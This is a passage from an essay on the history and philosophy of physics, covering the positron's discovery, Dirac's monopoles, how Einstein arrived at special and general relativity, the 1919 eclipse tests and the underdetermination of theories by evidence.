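Some of the tracks that Anderson had earlier attributed to protons were probably made by positrons. Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot also photographed positron tracks and misread them, in Paris in the spring of 1932. They were studying the penetrating radiation that beryllium gives off next to a polonium source, and had placed lead between the source and their cloud chamber. Several tracks looked like those of electrons but curved the wrong way. In April they reported that these were probably electrons moving towards the source.

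They sent a photograph to Bohr, who suggested that the electrons had scattered off the chamber walls. They answered that the particles had too much energy for that, but did not pursue the question. The tracks came from positrons moving away from the source.

By April 1932, Dirac's description of the particle and a report of its tracks were both in print. Anyone who had read both could have proposed, without doing an experiment, that Dirac's particle made the tracks. This is a better example of a discovery that could have been made from existing evidence than most of those in *Think Twice*. Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini made the connection only in February 1933, after Anderson's announcement and their own observations.

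In 1932, however, the photographs could not have settled the matter, because the tracks could have been made by electrons moving one way or positrons moving the other. In March 1933 Blackett, Occhialini and James Chadwick repeated the experiment with a metal plate across the chamber, as Anderson had done, and showed that the particles were positive.

### Whether it was Dirac's particle

Blackett and Occhialini, at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, had placed one Geiger counter above their cloud chamber and another below it, so that a particle passing through both triggered the camera. Of their first 100 photographs, 76 showed cosmic-ray tracks, compared with about 2 per cent by the usual method. By late 1932 they had about 700 photographs.

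Many of these photographs contained showers of tracks spreading from a single point. The particles had most likely moved away from that point, and on that basis about half were positive. In February 1933 Blackett and Occhialini attributed 14 tracks "almost certainly" to positive electrons and proposed that these were Dirac's anti-electrons.

It is hard to tell how much Dirac's theory influenced them. Ernest Rutherford, who directed the laboratory, said later that year that he regretted that the theory had come before the experiments, although Blackett had tried hard not to be influenced by it. Blackett recalled that nobody had taken the theory seriously. Leone and Robotti conclude that none of the three teams was looking for a positive electron.

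The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued that physicists had discovered three different particles: Anderson's, Dirac's, and Blackett and Occhialini's. As Creţu recounts, someone still had to show that the three were the same particle. Bohr dismissed Blackett's pictures as "pathological photographs". Pauli told Dirac in May 1933 that he did not believe in holes even if the anti-electron was real. For a time he preferred a positive electron with whole-number spin, which could not have been Dirac's particle but might have solved some problems with the atomic nucleus.

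Roqué argues that these doubts faded because physicists learned to make positrons. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *A look at the (relatively) rapid acceptance of antimatter* (2026) summarizes his account. In the spring of 1933, laboratories in Cambridge, Paris and Berlin produced positrons with radioactive sources, which physicists understood much better than cosmic rays. The new measurements agreed with calculations from Dirac's theory, and by late November Bohr had largely dropped his doubts.

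Anderson's photographs were good evidence for a light positive particle, but they did not show that such particles appear and vanish together with electrons, as Dirac's theory required. Physicists established this through experiments done after the question had been posed, so this part of the discovery needed new experiments in the strict sense.

### How much of the positron was in the equation

The physicist Kurt Gottfried writes in *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* that "not a shred of evidence" called for antiparticles, and that he knows of no other successful fundamental prediction that rested so purely on faith in a theory. He is right that no observation pointed to them directly, but "faith" understates the reasoning. Dirac's equation had already explained the electron's spin and magnetism, and the survival of ordinary matter had ruled out protons as the holes.

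However, the equation alone did not predict a new particle. Pashby (2012), in *Dirac's Prediction of the Positron*, argues that Dirac needed the filled sea to get from negative-energy solutions to positrons, and that physicists later dropped the sea. In modern theory, positrons are particles in their own right, with positive energy. Pauli and Victor Weisskopf showed in 1934 that charged particles without spin would also have antiparticles, even though they could not fill a sea because the exclusion principle does not apply to them.

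Pashby presents this as a problem for scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is good reason to think it at least roughly true. Realists usually reply that only the parts of a theory responsible for its success have to be true, but Dirac's sea was responsible for this prediction. Like Kepler's magnetic Sun, it was a false picture that led to a correct result. Realists can reasonably answer that the symmetry between the two charges, which Weyl used to derive the hole's mass, is still part of physics.

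Kelly claimed that even far cleverer physicists could learn nothing new about subatomic particles just by thinking. Dirac did propose a real particle, with the right mass and charge, before anyone had identified it. But his argument persuaded few people at the time, and Anderson found the particle without it. Leone and Robotti think the discovery was inevitable, given the equipment physicists were using. If so, Dirac's reasoning mattered more for explaining the positron than for finding it.

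### Magnetic monopoles

The anti-electron takes up about a page of the 1931 paper, which is mainly about magnetic monopoles. A monopole would be a north or south pole on its own. Every known magnet has both, and cutting a magnet in half gives two smaller magnets, each with both poles.

Dirac's argument concerned the phase of the electron's wave function, the stage the wave has reached in its cycle at each point. Around a closed loop, the total change in phase can differ by any whole number of cycles without affecting what anyone measures. Dirac showed that this freedom leaves room for an isolated magnetic pole if its strength *g* satisfies

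*eg* = *n*ħ*c*/2

where *e* is the electron's charge, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *n* is a whole number. If even one monopole existed, electric charge could come only in multiples of a fixed unit, which would explain a fact that physicists had no explanation for.

Since ħ*c*/*e*<sup>2</sup> is about 137, the weakest possible pole has a strength of 68.5*e*. Two opposite poles would attract each other 68.5<sup>2</sup>, or about 4,700, times as strongly as an electron and a proton. Dirac suggested that this might be why nobody had separated them. He wrote that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of" the possibility of such poles. Arthur Eddington refereed the paper and recommended publication, but he thought the new part unlikely to lead anywhere, according to the Royal Society's catalogue summary of his 1931 report.

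Nobody has confirmed a monopole in the 95 years since. Mitsou's *Magnetic monopoles* (2026) lists searches by the H1 experiment in Hamburg and by ATLAS, CMS and MoEDAL at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The MoEDAL team places metal blocks near the collisions and later checks them for trapped monopoles. It has also examined a piece of the CMS beam pipe. *MoEDAL-MAPP* (2026) describes an expanded collaboration that is continuing the search. These failures do not refute Dirac's theory, because it fixes a monopole's strength but not its mass, and monopoles may be too heavy for any existing collider to produce.

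The anti-electron had better theoretical support than the monopole. Physicists had to deal with the negative-energy states, whereas Dirac's argument about monopoles showed only that quantum mechanics allows them. Yet Dirac described the two ideas as comparable in many respects, and he sounded more confident about the monopole.

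## Einstein: relativity from conflicts between accepted principles

Dirac predicted the positron by making quantum mechanics agree with special relativity. Einstein had arrived at special relativity similarly in 1905, by trying to keep two principles that seemed to contradict each other. General relativity, which he finished in 1915, began with a conflict between special relativity and Newton's law of gravity. Physicists had spent decades trying to detect the Earth's motion through space before Einstein published special relativity, but hardly anyone thought gravity needed a new theory when he began work on general relativity.

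### Electrodynamics and the relativity of motion

A ball dropped in a smoothly moving train falls just as it would at the station, and no mechanical experiment inside the train can show whether the train is moving. This principle of relativity holds for any steady motion in a straight line. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light seemed to conflict with this principle. In Maxwell's theory, light travels at a speed *c*, about 300,000 kilometres a second, which physicists took to be its speed relative to the ether. Someone moving through the ether should therefore measure a different speed and be able to tell that they were moving.

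Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, began with a magnet and a coil of wire. If either moves towards the other, a current flows in the wire, and its strength depends only on their relative motion. But physicists explained the current in two ways, depending on which one moved. If the wire moves through the ether and the magnet is still, the magnetic field pushes directly on the charges in the wire. If the magnet moves and the wire is still, the changing magnetic field creates an electric field, which pushes the charges.

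Einstein recalled in 1920 that he had found it "unbearable" to treat a magnet moving past a conductor and a conductor moving past a magnet as two different cases. He concluded that whether an electric field is present depends on the observer's motion. A charge moving at speed *v* across a magnetic field of strength *H* feels a force of *vH*/*c* per unit of charge. To an observer moving with the charge, it is at rest, so the same force must come from an electric field of strength *vH*/*c*. Einstein needed no new measurement to reach this conclusion, since Michael Faraday had discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831.

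The example is less conclusive than it looks. In *Einstein's Investigations of Galilean Covariant Electrodynamics Prior to 1905*, the philosopher and historian John Norton (2004) points out that other parts of Maxwell's theory did not fit the principle of relativity. Two like charges at rest in the ether repel each other. If they move side by side through it, each also produces a magnetic field that weakens the repulsion, so the theory implied that motion through the ether had a real effect. August Föppl had described this problem in a textbook that Einstein may have read. Norton attributes Einstein's success partly to his stubbornness about the principle of relativity, but warns against treating that stubbornness as foresight.

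### Giving up absolute time

Einstein at first kept the principle of relativity and gave up Maxwell's constant speed of light. For some time he considered an emission theory, in which light leaves its source at speed *c* relative to the source, as a bullet leaves a gun. Such a theory requires no ether, but it allows an observer to catch up with light from a source that is moving away fast enough. Einstein had imagined chasing a light beam at sixteen. An observer who caught up with the light would see a wave frozen in space, which nobody had ever seen and Maxwell's equations do not allow.

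Norton reconstructs a stronger objection from Einstein's later remarks. At any one instant, a frozen wave and a moving wave can look exactly alike. Equations like Maxwell's determine what a field will do next from its present state, so they would predict the same future for both waves unless the light also differed in some way that depended on how its source was moving. But experimenters had found that light differs only in intensity, colour and polarization (the direction in which it vibrates). Einstein could therefore reject a whole class of theories using evidence that others had already gathered.

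In 1905 Einstein adopted both principles as postulates. The first is that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion. The second is that light in empty space always travels at *c*, however its source moves. They appear to contradict each other, because an observer who runs after a light beam ought to see it moving more slowly. Einstein saw that they conflict only if we also assume that all observers agree about which distant events happen at the same time.

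Suppose a rod is moving lengthwise at half the speed of light, and observers at rest measure it as 300,000 kilometres long. By their clocks, a flash of light sent from the back of the rod takes 2 seconds to catch up with the front, because the front is moving away. A flash sent from the front reaches the back in two thirds of a second. Observers riding on the rod must also find that light travels at *c* in both directions, so they set their clocks to make the two trips take equal times. The two groups therefore disagree about whether the clocks at the ends of the rod show the same time. In Einstein's theory neither group is wrong, and the times they give to an event are related by

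*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*<sup>2</sup>) / √(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>/*c*<sup>2</sup>)

where *x* is the event's position along the direction of motion. Once Einstein had this idea, he needed only five or six weeks to finish the paper. Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, have since written the step out as formal rules and modelled it with a computer program.

### Which experiments mattered

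Textbooks long said that special relativity came from an 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them. If the Earth moved through the ether at 30 kilometres a second, the travel times should have differed by about one part in a hundred million. The apparatus could have detected this, but they found nothing like the expected difference. In 1949 the physicist Robert Millikan wrote that Einstein had simply accepted this result as a fact and worked out its consequences.

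The historian Gerald Holton, in *Origins of the Special Theory of Relativity*, found little support for this story. Einstein's own accounts varied over time, from "considerable influence" to "negligible effect". The records are also poor. Norton contrasts the few remarks in Einstein's letters before 1905 with the seven years of papers, private calculations and correspondence that exist for general relativity.

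Einstein probably knew of the Michelson-Morley result. Jeroen van Dongen, in *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment*, cites a letter showing that in 1899 Einstein read a review of thirteen ether experiments that included it. In a talk at a Chicago school in 1921, Einstein said that he had wondered as a student how to detect the Earth's motion, then learned that Michelson and others had already tried. He gave a similar account in Kyoto the next year, but translators disagree about what he said. In one translation he learned of the result as a student, and in another he only says what he would have concluded if he had known it. Van Dongen trusts these accounts more than Einstein's later denials, though he does not think they show that Millikan's story was right. *Can we trust Einstein's accounts of the genesis of special relativity?* likewise finds that Einstein's recollections agree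 better than they first appear to.

The historian John Stachel noticed that Einstein always cited the Michelson–Morley experiment as evidence for the principle of relativity, whereas most later writers cite it for the constant speed of light. Einstein was right, because the light source moved with the apparatus, so an emission theory, in which the speed of light depends on the motion of its source, predicts the same null result. Zahavy makes the usual mistake of equating the result with the second postulate. Once Einstein was convinced of the principle of relativity, the experiment could not help him choose between the remaining theories.

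Einstein said that two older results had influenced him more and that they "were enough". One was stellar aberration. Because the Earth moves at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, stars appear shifted by up to about 20 arcseconds in the direction of its motion. The other was Hippolyte Fizeau's measurement in 1851 of the speed of light in flowing water. In still water light travels at *c*/*n*, where *n* is about 1.33. If the water flows at speed *u* in the same direction, one might expect the light to travel at *c*/*n* + *u*, but Fizeau's result was close to

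*c*/*n* + *u*(1 − 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>)

so the light gained only about 43 per cent of the water's speed.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had explained both results in 1895 with what he called local time, a time that varies from place to place in a moving system:

*t*′ = *t* − *ux*/*c*<sup>2</sup>

Lorentz used local time as a device for calculation. Norton shows that local time accounts for both results almost without the rest of electrodynamics. If the same time applies throughout the moving water, light gains the water's full speed, but if local time applies, light gains only the fraction that Fizeau found. Einstein's own formula for time reduces to local time at low speeds. Norton suggests that these experiments led Einstein to the relativity of simultaneity. This fits Einstein's remarks well, though no document from the time confirms it.

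If Norton is right, special relativity owed more to existing evidence than the image of Einstein as a solitary thinker suggests. That evidence also brought other people close to the same theory. According to the editors' notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, Einstein knew Lorentz's work of 1895 but not his later papers. Lorentz went on to develop a rival theory with many of the same equations. Norton writes on his web page *history of special relativity* that once Maxwell's electrodynamics was in place, little could have stopped something like special relativity from emerging. Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, goes further and calls Maxwell's theory the true revolution.

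Holton instead concludes from the minor role of Michelson's experiment that major discoveries depend on private insight. *Einstein's Discovery of Special Relativity* (2022) accepts his historical account but objects that reasons can be public and objective without being experimental results. The objection seems right here, since any physicist could have examined the argument about the magnet and the coil.

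### Kaufmann's apparent disproof

In 1906 the experimenter Walter Kaufmann published the first paper in the *Annalen der Physik* to mention Einstein's theory. He had used electric and magnetic fields to deflect fast electrons from radium. All the competing theories predicted that electrons become harder to deflect as they speed up, as though their mass increased, but the predicted increases differed. At half the speed of light, the increase is 15 per cent in Einstein's theory and Lorentz's, and 12 per cent in Max Abraham's, which treats the electron as a rigid sphere. Kaufmann concluded that his results were not compatible with the theory of Lorentz and Einstein.

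In his 1907 reply, as Holton describes it, Einstein found no error in Kaufmann's calculations and admitted that the theories of Abraham and Alfred Bucherer fitted the measurements better. He still thought those theories improbable, because their assumptions about the electron's mass did not follow from any theory that explained a wider range of phenomena. Max Planck examined Kaufmann's data and concluded that they were not precise enough to settle the question. Henri Poincaré, who had worked on relativity for longer than Einstein, was ready to accept Kaufmann's result.

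The error was in Kaufmann's experiment. Lorentz later explained that the vacuum had been too poor and that sparks sometimes passed between the plates producing the electric field, so nobody could be sure the field was uniform. Physicists fully recognized the problem only in 1916, after Charles-Eugène Guye and Charles Lavanchy had made better measurements.

Holton admires Einstein for putting a convincing theory above the latest laboratory result, and writes that "again and again he turned out to be right". But Mendeleev was just as firm when he was wrong about the atomic weight of tellurium as when he was right about the density of gallium. Einstein's reply was stronger than mere confidence because it gave other people a reason they could assess for distrusting the rival theories. He also did not claim that reasoning had established his own theory, and wrote that only a great variety of observations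 could decide whether it was correct.

### Gravity and acceleration

The 1905 paper predicted that a clock at the equator would run slightly slower than an identical one at a pole, because the Earth's rotation carries it along. At the equator's speed of 465 metres a second, it would lose about a ten-millionth of a second a day. This is false for clocks at sea level, because gravity also affects clocks and the Earth's bulge at the equator makes the two effects cancel. Einstein could not have known this, because special relativity had no account of gravity.

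Special relativity also conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change at the same instant. Under special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant, so Newton's law could not hold for all of them.

Einstein took up the problem in 1907 while writing a review of relativity for the physicist Johannes Stark. He realized that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, an idea he later called his happiest thought. Conversely, someone in a closed box accelerating upwards through empty space feels pressed to the floor, and anything they let go of appears to fall. According to the equivalence principle, no experiment inside a small box can distinguish this acceleration from gravity. Gravity must therefore bend light, because a beam crossing the accelerating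 box would appear to curve towards the floor.

The principle requires all bodies to fall at the same rate, as Galileo had found. In Newtonian terms, a body's inertial mass, which measures its resistance to acceleration, must equal its gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Newton's pendulum experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a thousand. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös tested it more precisely by hanging different materials from the ends of a beam on a fine wire. The pull of gravity depends on gravitational mass, while the outward effect of the Earth's rotation depends on inertial mass, so the beam would twist if the ratio of the two masses differed between the materials. By Zahavy's figures, Eötvös confirmed the equality to one part in a billion.

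Einstein later said that he had not doubted the equality of inertial and gravitational mass even before he knew of Eötvös's results. That seems believable, since nobody had ever found an exception. But Eötvös's more precise measurements supported the equivalence principle much better than Newton's did, because a theory that treats gravity and acceleration as the same thing would be wrong if the two masses differed even slightly. Einstein's contribution was to treat the equality as a clue, when Newtonian physicists had regarded it as a coincidence.

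### The *Entwurf* theory

By 1912 Einstein had decided that gravity should be described as a curvature of space and time. He asked Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and old friend in Zurich, for help, and in 1913 they published a theory known as the *Entwurf*, German for "sketch". The new quantity was the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point that determines distances and times nearby. Einstein and Grossmann needed equations for how matter shapes the metric, and they wanted these equations to conserve energy, hold in as many coordinate systems as possible and give Newton's law when gravity is weak.

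Grossmann found the right mathematical object, a measure of curvature devised by Bernhard Riemann, and derived from it something very close to the final equations. He and Einstein rejected this result because it did not seem to give Newton's law. Their mistake was to assume that a weak, unchanging gravitational field affects time but leaves space flat. In the correct theory, it curves space as well. Einstein then built a different set of equations from physical requirements such as energy conservation.

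Checking the *Entwurf* theory against Mercury's orbit could have exposed the error. Einstein and Michele Besso calculated in 1913 that, under the theory, Mercury's perihelion would advance by only 18 arcseconds a century, well short of the 43 that astronomers needed to explain. Einstein did not publish the figure and kept the theory for two more years.

In March 1914 Einstein wrote to Besso that he no longer doubted "the correctness of the whole system", meaning his *Entwurf* theory, whether or not a coming eclipse confirmed it. Holton quotes this letter as an example of Einstein's justified trust in a convincing theory, but the theory was wrong, and Einstein gave it up the following year. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that Einstein had ample grounds for confidence in general relativity before anyone tested it. He may have had good grounds in 1915, but his confidence isn't evidence that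 he did, because he had been just as sure of the wrong equations.

### Mercury and the final equations

By the summer of 1915 the *Entwurf* was in trouble. Besides its failure with Mercury, Einstein found that it could not treat rotation as he wanted and that his argument for its being the only possible theory was flawed. He went back to the requirement that the equations hold in every coordinate system. Knowing that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem, he presented four papers to the Prussian Academy in November, one a week. The first two sets of equations still needed correction. On 25 November he presented the final ones, which are now usually written

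*R*<sub>ik</sub> − ½*g*<sub>ik</sub>*R* = (8π*G*/*c*<sup>4</sup>)*T*<sub>ik</sub>

The left side describes the curvature of space and time using the metric *g*<sub>ik</sub> and two quantities calculated from it. On the right side, *T*<sub>ik</sub> describes matter and energy, and *G* is Newton's gravitational constant.

A week earlier, he had already worked out Mercury's orbit. He could do so before the equations were final because the last correction affects only places where there is matter, and Mercury moves through nearly empty space. In each revolution, the perihelion advances by an angle of

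6π*GM* / (*c*<sup>2</sup>*a*(1 − *e*<sup>2</sup>))

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is Mercury's mean distance from the Sun and *e* is the eccentricity of its orbit. The calculation needs only these values:

- *GM*/*c*<sup>2</sup> for the Sun is 1.477 kilometres, and multiplying by 6π gives 27.8 kilometres.
- *a* is 57.9 million kilometres and *e* is 0.2056, so *a*(1 − *e*<sup>2</sup>) is 55.5 million kilometres.
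- Dividing the first result by the second gives an angle of 0.000000502 radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds.
- Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43 arcseconds.

Astronomers at the time estimated the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion at 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5. Nobody could adjust anything in Einstein's formula to improve the fit, as they could with Vulcan's mass or the exponent in Newton's law.

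Scerri and Worrall count Mercury's orbit, which was existing evidence, as full support for general relativity. This needs a small qualification, since the *Entwurf* theory's failure with Mercury was one of Einstein's reasons for giving it up. But he did not use the size of the anomaly, 43 arcseconds per century, to construct the replacement. Nobody could have worked out the new equations knowing only that the *Entwurf* gave too small an answer.

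### Light passing the Sun

Einstein first calculated how much the Sun bends starlight in 1911, using the equivalence principle. For light that just grazes the Sun, his formula was

2*GM* / (*c*<sup>2</sup>*r*)

where *r* is the Sun's radius, 696,000 kilometres. This gives 0.87 arcseconds with modern values, and Einstein published 0.83. Newton's theory gives the same answer if light is treated as a stream of fast particles. In the 1915 theory the curvature of space contributes as much again, which doubles the deflection to 1.75 arcseconds. The principle was sound, but in 1911 Einstein had only half of the effect.

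| Theory | Deflection at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Unexplained advance of Mercury accounted for (arcseconds a century) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, with light as particles | 0.87 | 0 |
| *Entwurf* (1913) | 0.87 | 18 |
| General relativity (1915) | 1.75 | 43 |

Astronomers can see stars close to the Sun only during a total eclipse. They compare the stars' positions in photographs taken during the eclipse with their positions in photographs taken at night some months earlier or later. Erwin Freundlich, a Berlin astronomer, took an expedition to Crimea for the eclipse of 21 August 1914. Germany declared war on Russia three weeks before the eclipse, and the Russians interned the Germans and seized their instruments. An American team was free to observe from Russia, but clouds blocked its view.

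Good photographs of the 1914 eclipse would probably have shown starlight deflected about twice as much as Einstein was then predicting. Astronomers would have had evidence against the *Entwurf* theory a year before he abandoned it, and his doubled prediction in 1915 might have looked like an adjustment to fit the result. Because no such photographs were taken, he published the new value before anyone had measured the deflection, which made the later test of the theory cleaner.

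British astronomers made the test during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Arthur Eddington went to Príncipe, an island off West Africa, and a second team went to Sobral in Brazil. The main telescope at Sobral had lost focus in the heat, and its blurred plates gave 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value. A smaller telescope there gave 1.98, with a probable error of 0.12. Cloud left Eddington with few stars to measure, but he got 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30. The astronomers discounted the blurred plates and announced that the results supported Einstein.

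Critics have accused the astronomers who measured the 1919 eclipse plates of choosing the results they wanted. But the sharpest plates did show the larger deflection that Einstein predicted. When astronomers remeasured the plates by machine in 1979, the blurred ones gave about 1.55 arcseconds. The 1919 results were strong evidence against the Newtonian value but only a rough check on Einstein's. Radio telescopes have since confirmed his value to within a few hundredths of a per cent.

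When a telegram brought the results of the 1919 eclipse observations, Einstein showed it to his student Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider and told her he had known the theory was correct. She asked what he would have said if the result had gone the other way, and he answered that he would have felt sorry for God. He had better reason to be confident than in 1914, because the theory had since explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit without adjustment. But other physicists still needed the eclipse photographs, and only new observations could confirm the prediction that starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds near the Sun.

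### Principle, mathematics or data

Holton compares two incompatible accounts Einstein gave of how he reached relativity. In a London lecture in 1921, Einstein said the theory was "not speculative in origin" and came entirely from the wish to fit observed facts. In Oxford in 1933, he said that nature embodies the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas and that "the creative principle resides in mathematics". He added that experience could suggest the right concepts and test the results, but that nobody could deduce the concepts from it.

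Einstein gave the second account after years of looking for a new theory by mathematical means. Van Dongen reports that historians have found his later recollections, particularly of general relativity, often coloured by that work. The account is still partly true. In 1912 the mathematics of curvature led Grossmann almost to the right equations, but a physical argument based on a false idea of weak fields led him and Einstein away from them. Einstein succeeded in 1915 after returning to a mathematical requirement.

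Einstein looked to curvature because of the equivalence principle, which came from the fact that all bodies fall alike. Mathematics would not have led him there, because the simplest mathematical option was to leave space and time flat and write a theory of gravity resembling Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The physical principle seems to have done the most to determine what kind of theory he looked for, and the mathematics limited which equations he could write down.

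Newton's theory left Einstein few errors to learn from, as Zahavy stresses, but its accuracy was evidence about what a replacement would have to look like. Any new theory had to reproduce two centuries of successful predictions about planets, moons and falling bodies, which ruled out most of the equations Einstein might have written. He misjudged which equations met this requirement, and the mistake misled him for two years.

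### Thirty years of unified field theory

Einstein spent much of his time until his death in 1955 looking for a theory that would combine gravity and electromagnetism. He hoped it would also explain particles and do away with the chance events of quantum mechanics. He tried adding a fifth dimension, as Theodor Kaluza had proposed, and then a geometry based on work by Eddington. In 1928 he turned to a geometry called distant parallelism. Newspapers reported it as a triumph, but he abandoned it within a few years. From 1945 he worked mainly on a generalized form of the metric. None of these attempts produced a theory that physicists accepted.

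The method resembled the one Einstein believed had worked in 1915, choosing a mathematical structure and looking for the simplest equations it allowed. In a 1938 letter he said he sought the only trustworthy source of truth in mathematical simplicity. Van Dongen writes that the programme had "virtually no exchange with empirical science".

It also lacked anything like the equivalence principle. All bodies fall alike under gravity, so it makes sense to treat gravity as a property of space and time rather than of the bodies. But in the same electric field, an electron and a proton accelerate in opposite directions, and the much lighter electron accelerates far more. Einstein had no comparable fact to guide his choice among the many available geometries.

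Einstein had little evidence to guide his last attempt to unify gravity and electromagnetism. The metric of general relativity is a symmetric four-by-four table, so only ten of its sixteen entries are independent. Einstein dropped the symmetry, which freed six more entries, the same number as the components of the electromagnetic field (three electric and three magnetic). The match was suggestive in the same way as Kepler's nested solids. In 1953 the physicist Joseph Callaway found that charged particles in the theory would move as if they had no charge. Experimenters had been measuring the forces between charges since the eighteenth century, so Callaway needed no new observation to see that this was wrong.

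## When existing evidence is enough to single out a theory

Einstein had far more experimental results in 1950 than in 1915, but they did not help him choose between the theories he was considering. Evidence singles out a theory only if the rival theories predict something different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Adding up the bill again would not show which, so we would have to look in the bag.

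Underdetermination of this sort is transient, because new evidence can end it. It is permanent if no possible observation could decide between the theories.

### Lorentz and Einstein

The standard example of permanent underdetermination is the choice between special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory in its final form. Lorentz held that the ether exists and that only clocks at rest in it show the true time. A body moving through the ether at speed *v* shrinks along its direction of motion, and every process in it slows down, both by the factor

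√(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>/*c*<sup>2</sup>)

Suppose a rod moves lengthwise through the ether at 0.6*c*. At rest the rod is one light-second long, the distance light travels in a second. In motion it shrinks by a factor of 0.8, to 0.8 light-seconds. Light sent from the back has to catch up with the front, which takes 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2 seconds. The return trip takes 0.8/(1 + 0.6) = 0.5 seconds, so the round trip takes 2.5 seconds of true time.

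An observer riding on the rod has a clock that runs slow and records 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 seconds. Their ruler has shrunk as much as the rod, so they still measure the rod as one light-second long. They conclude that light covered two light-seconds in two seconds, a speed of exactly *c*. If they then set clocks at the two ends by assuming that light takes equally long in each direction, the front clock ends up 0.6 seconds behind the back one, and light seems to take one second each way.

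Lorentz would say that the observer's ruler, clock and method of setting clocks are all wrong but that the errors cancel, while Einstein would say that none of them is wrong. Both would predict the same reading on every instrument, so no measurement can show who is right.

Lorentz's theory became exactly equivalent to relativity only after revision. The contraction he first proposed accounted for little beyond the Michelson–Morley experiment. Even his 1904 version implied that charging a moving capacitor would give it a slight jolt, too small to detect, whereas relativity implies no jolt. To remove such differences, Lorentz had to adopt relativity's relations between energy, mass and momentum. He maintained until his death that the choice between the two theories was a matter of taste.

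Most physicists disagree, and philosophers have tried to explain why. Janssen's *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* treats Lorentz's and Einstein's theories as competing interpretations of the same mathematical symmetry. Lorentz had proved that the laws of electromagnetism have this symmetry, but had to assume that the laws governing matter have it too. His theory leaves that agreement as an unexplained coincidence. In Einstein's theory, all the laws share the symmetry because it belongs to space and time.

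Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, doubts that considerations like simplicity can objectively settle the choice between the two theories, but thinks that evidence can. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin have pointed out that even when two theories make identical predictions, one can gain support from a broader theory that implies it. General relativity includes special relativity as the case without gravity, and it explained the orbit of Mercury. That support came ten years after Einstein's 1905 paper, so it could not have helped anyone choose at the time.

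Norton has suggested that pairs of theories like Einstein's and Lorentz's are often really one theory, with one version containing a surplus part that makes no difference to anything. Here the surplus would be the ether's state of rest. Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, offers the case as a counterexample. Her conclusion seems right, because motion through the ether is the only cause Lorentz's theory gives for the shrinking of rods.

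The evidence of 1905 was enough to single out a set of equations, but not the account of space and time behind them. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates how many bits of evidence it takes to single out a hypothesis, assuming that the hypotheses predict different things. No measurement could separate Einstein's theory from Lorentz's, because each possible result has the same probability under both. The difference still mattered for later discoveries, because Einstein could hardly have gone on to develop curved space-time if he had kept Lorentz's ether and true time.

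### Alternatives nobody had thought of

Theories that make exactly the same predictions are rare, and the convincing examples nearly all come from mathematical physics. Philosophers can construct more by trivial means, such as adding to Newton's theory the claim that the whole universe is drifting at some undetectable speed, or proposing that a theory is true whenever anybody looks and false otherwise. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) that the first kind adds a claim physicists can drop without changing the theory's predictions, and that the second is ordinary scepticism about everything. He thinks scientists should worry more about theories that nobody has thought of, which fit all the evidence collected so far but make different predictions.

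Stanford argues from history. As mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to Einstein, the evidence that supported each accepted theory would also have supported its eventual replacement, but nobody had conceived of the replacement. Because this has happened repeatedly and in many fields, he infers that today's theories probably also have well-supported alternatives that nobody has conceived of.

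His detailed cases concern heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. In this account, called pangenesis, the parent's features help cause the offspring's. Darwin never considered that both might instead be effects of the same inherited material, and he failed to grasp the idea even when his cousin Francis Galton suggested it to him.

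Darwin had already made a simpler mistake of this kind in geology. In 1839 he argued that the three level terraces along the sides of Glen Roy, a valley in Scotland, were ancient sea beaches. They looked like the shores of a lake, but he ruled out a lake because he could find no sign of the barrier that would have held the water in. Louis Agassiz soon suggested that the barrier was a glacier, which had since melted. Darwin wrote in his autobiography that the error had taught him "never to trust in science to the principle of exclusion".

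Some philosophers reply that an unknown rival is no reason to give up a good theory. Philip Kitcher says he will consider an alternative once critics produce one. This is reasonable advice for a working scientist, who can't test a theory that nobody has stated, but it doesn't answer Stanford, who never claimed to know what the rival is. A better reply is that new theories often keep much of the theories they replace. Newton's law still gives very nearly the right orbit for Mars, so a physicist who trusted it in 1800 was right about most of what anyone could measure, despite being wrong about the nature of gravity.

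If Stanford is right that the evidence available in 1800 supported general relativity as well as it supported Newton's theory, then someone clever enough could have proposed general relativity in 1800 without any new experiment, but would have had no good reason to prefer it. Reasoning that eliminates rivals can establish a theory only if scientists have thought of the right rivals, and Stanford's cases suggest that they are bad at thinking of them all.

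### Three frames of a falling apple

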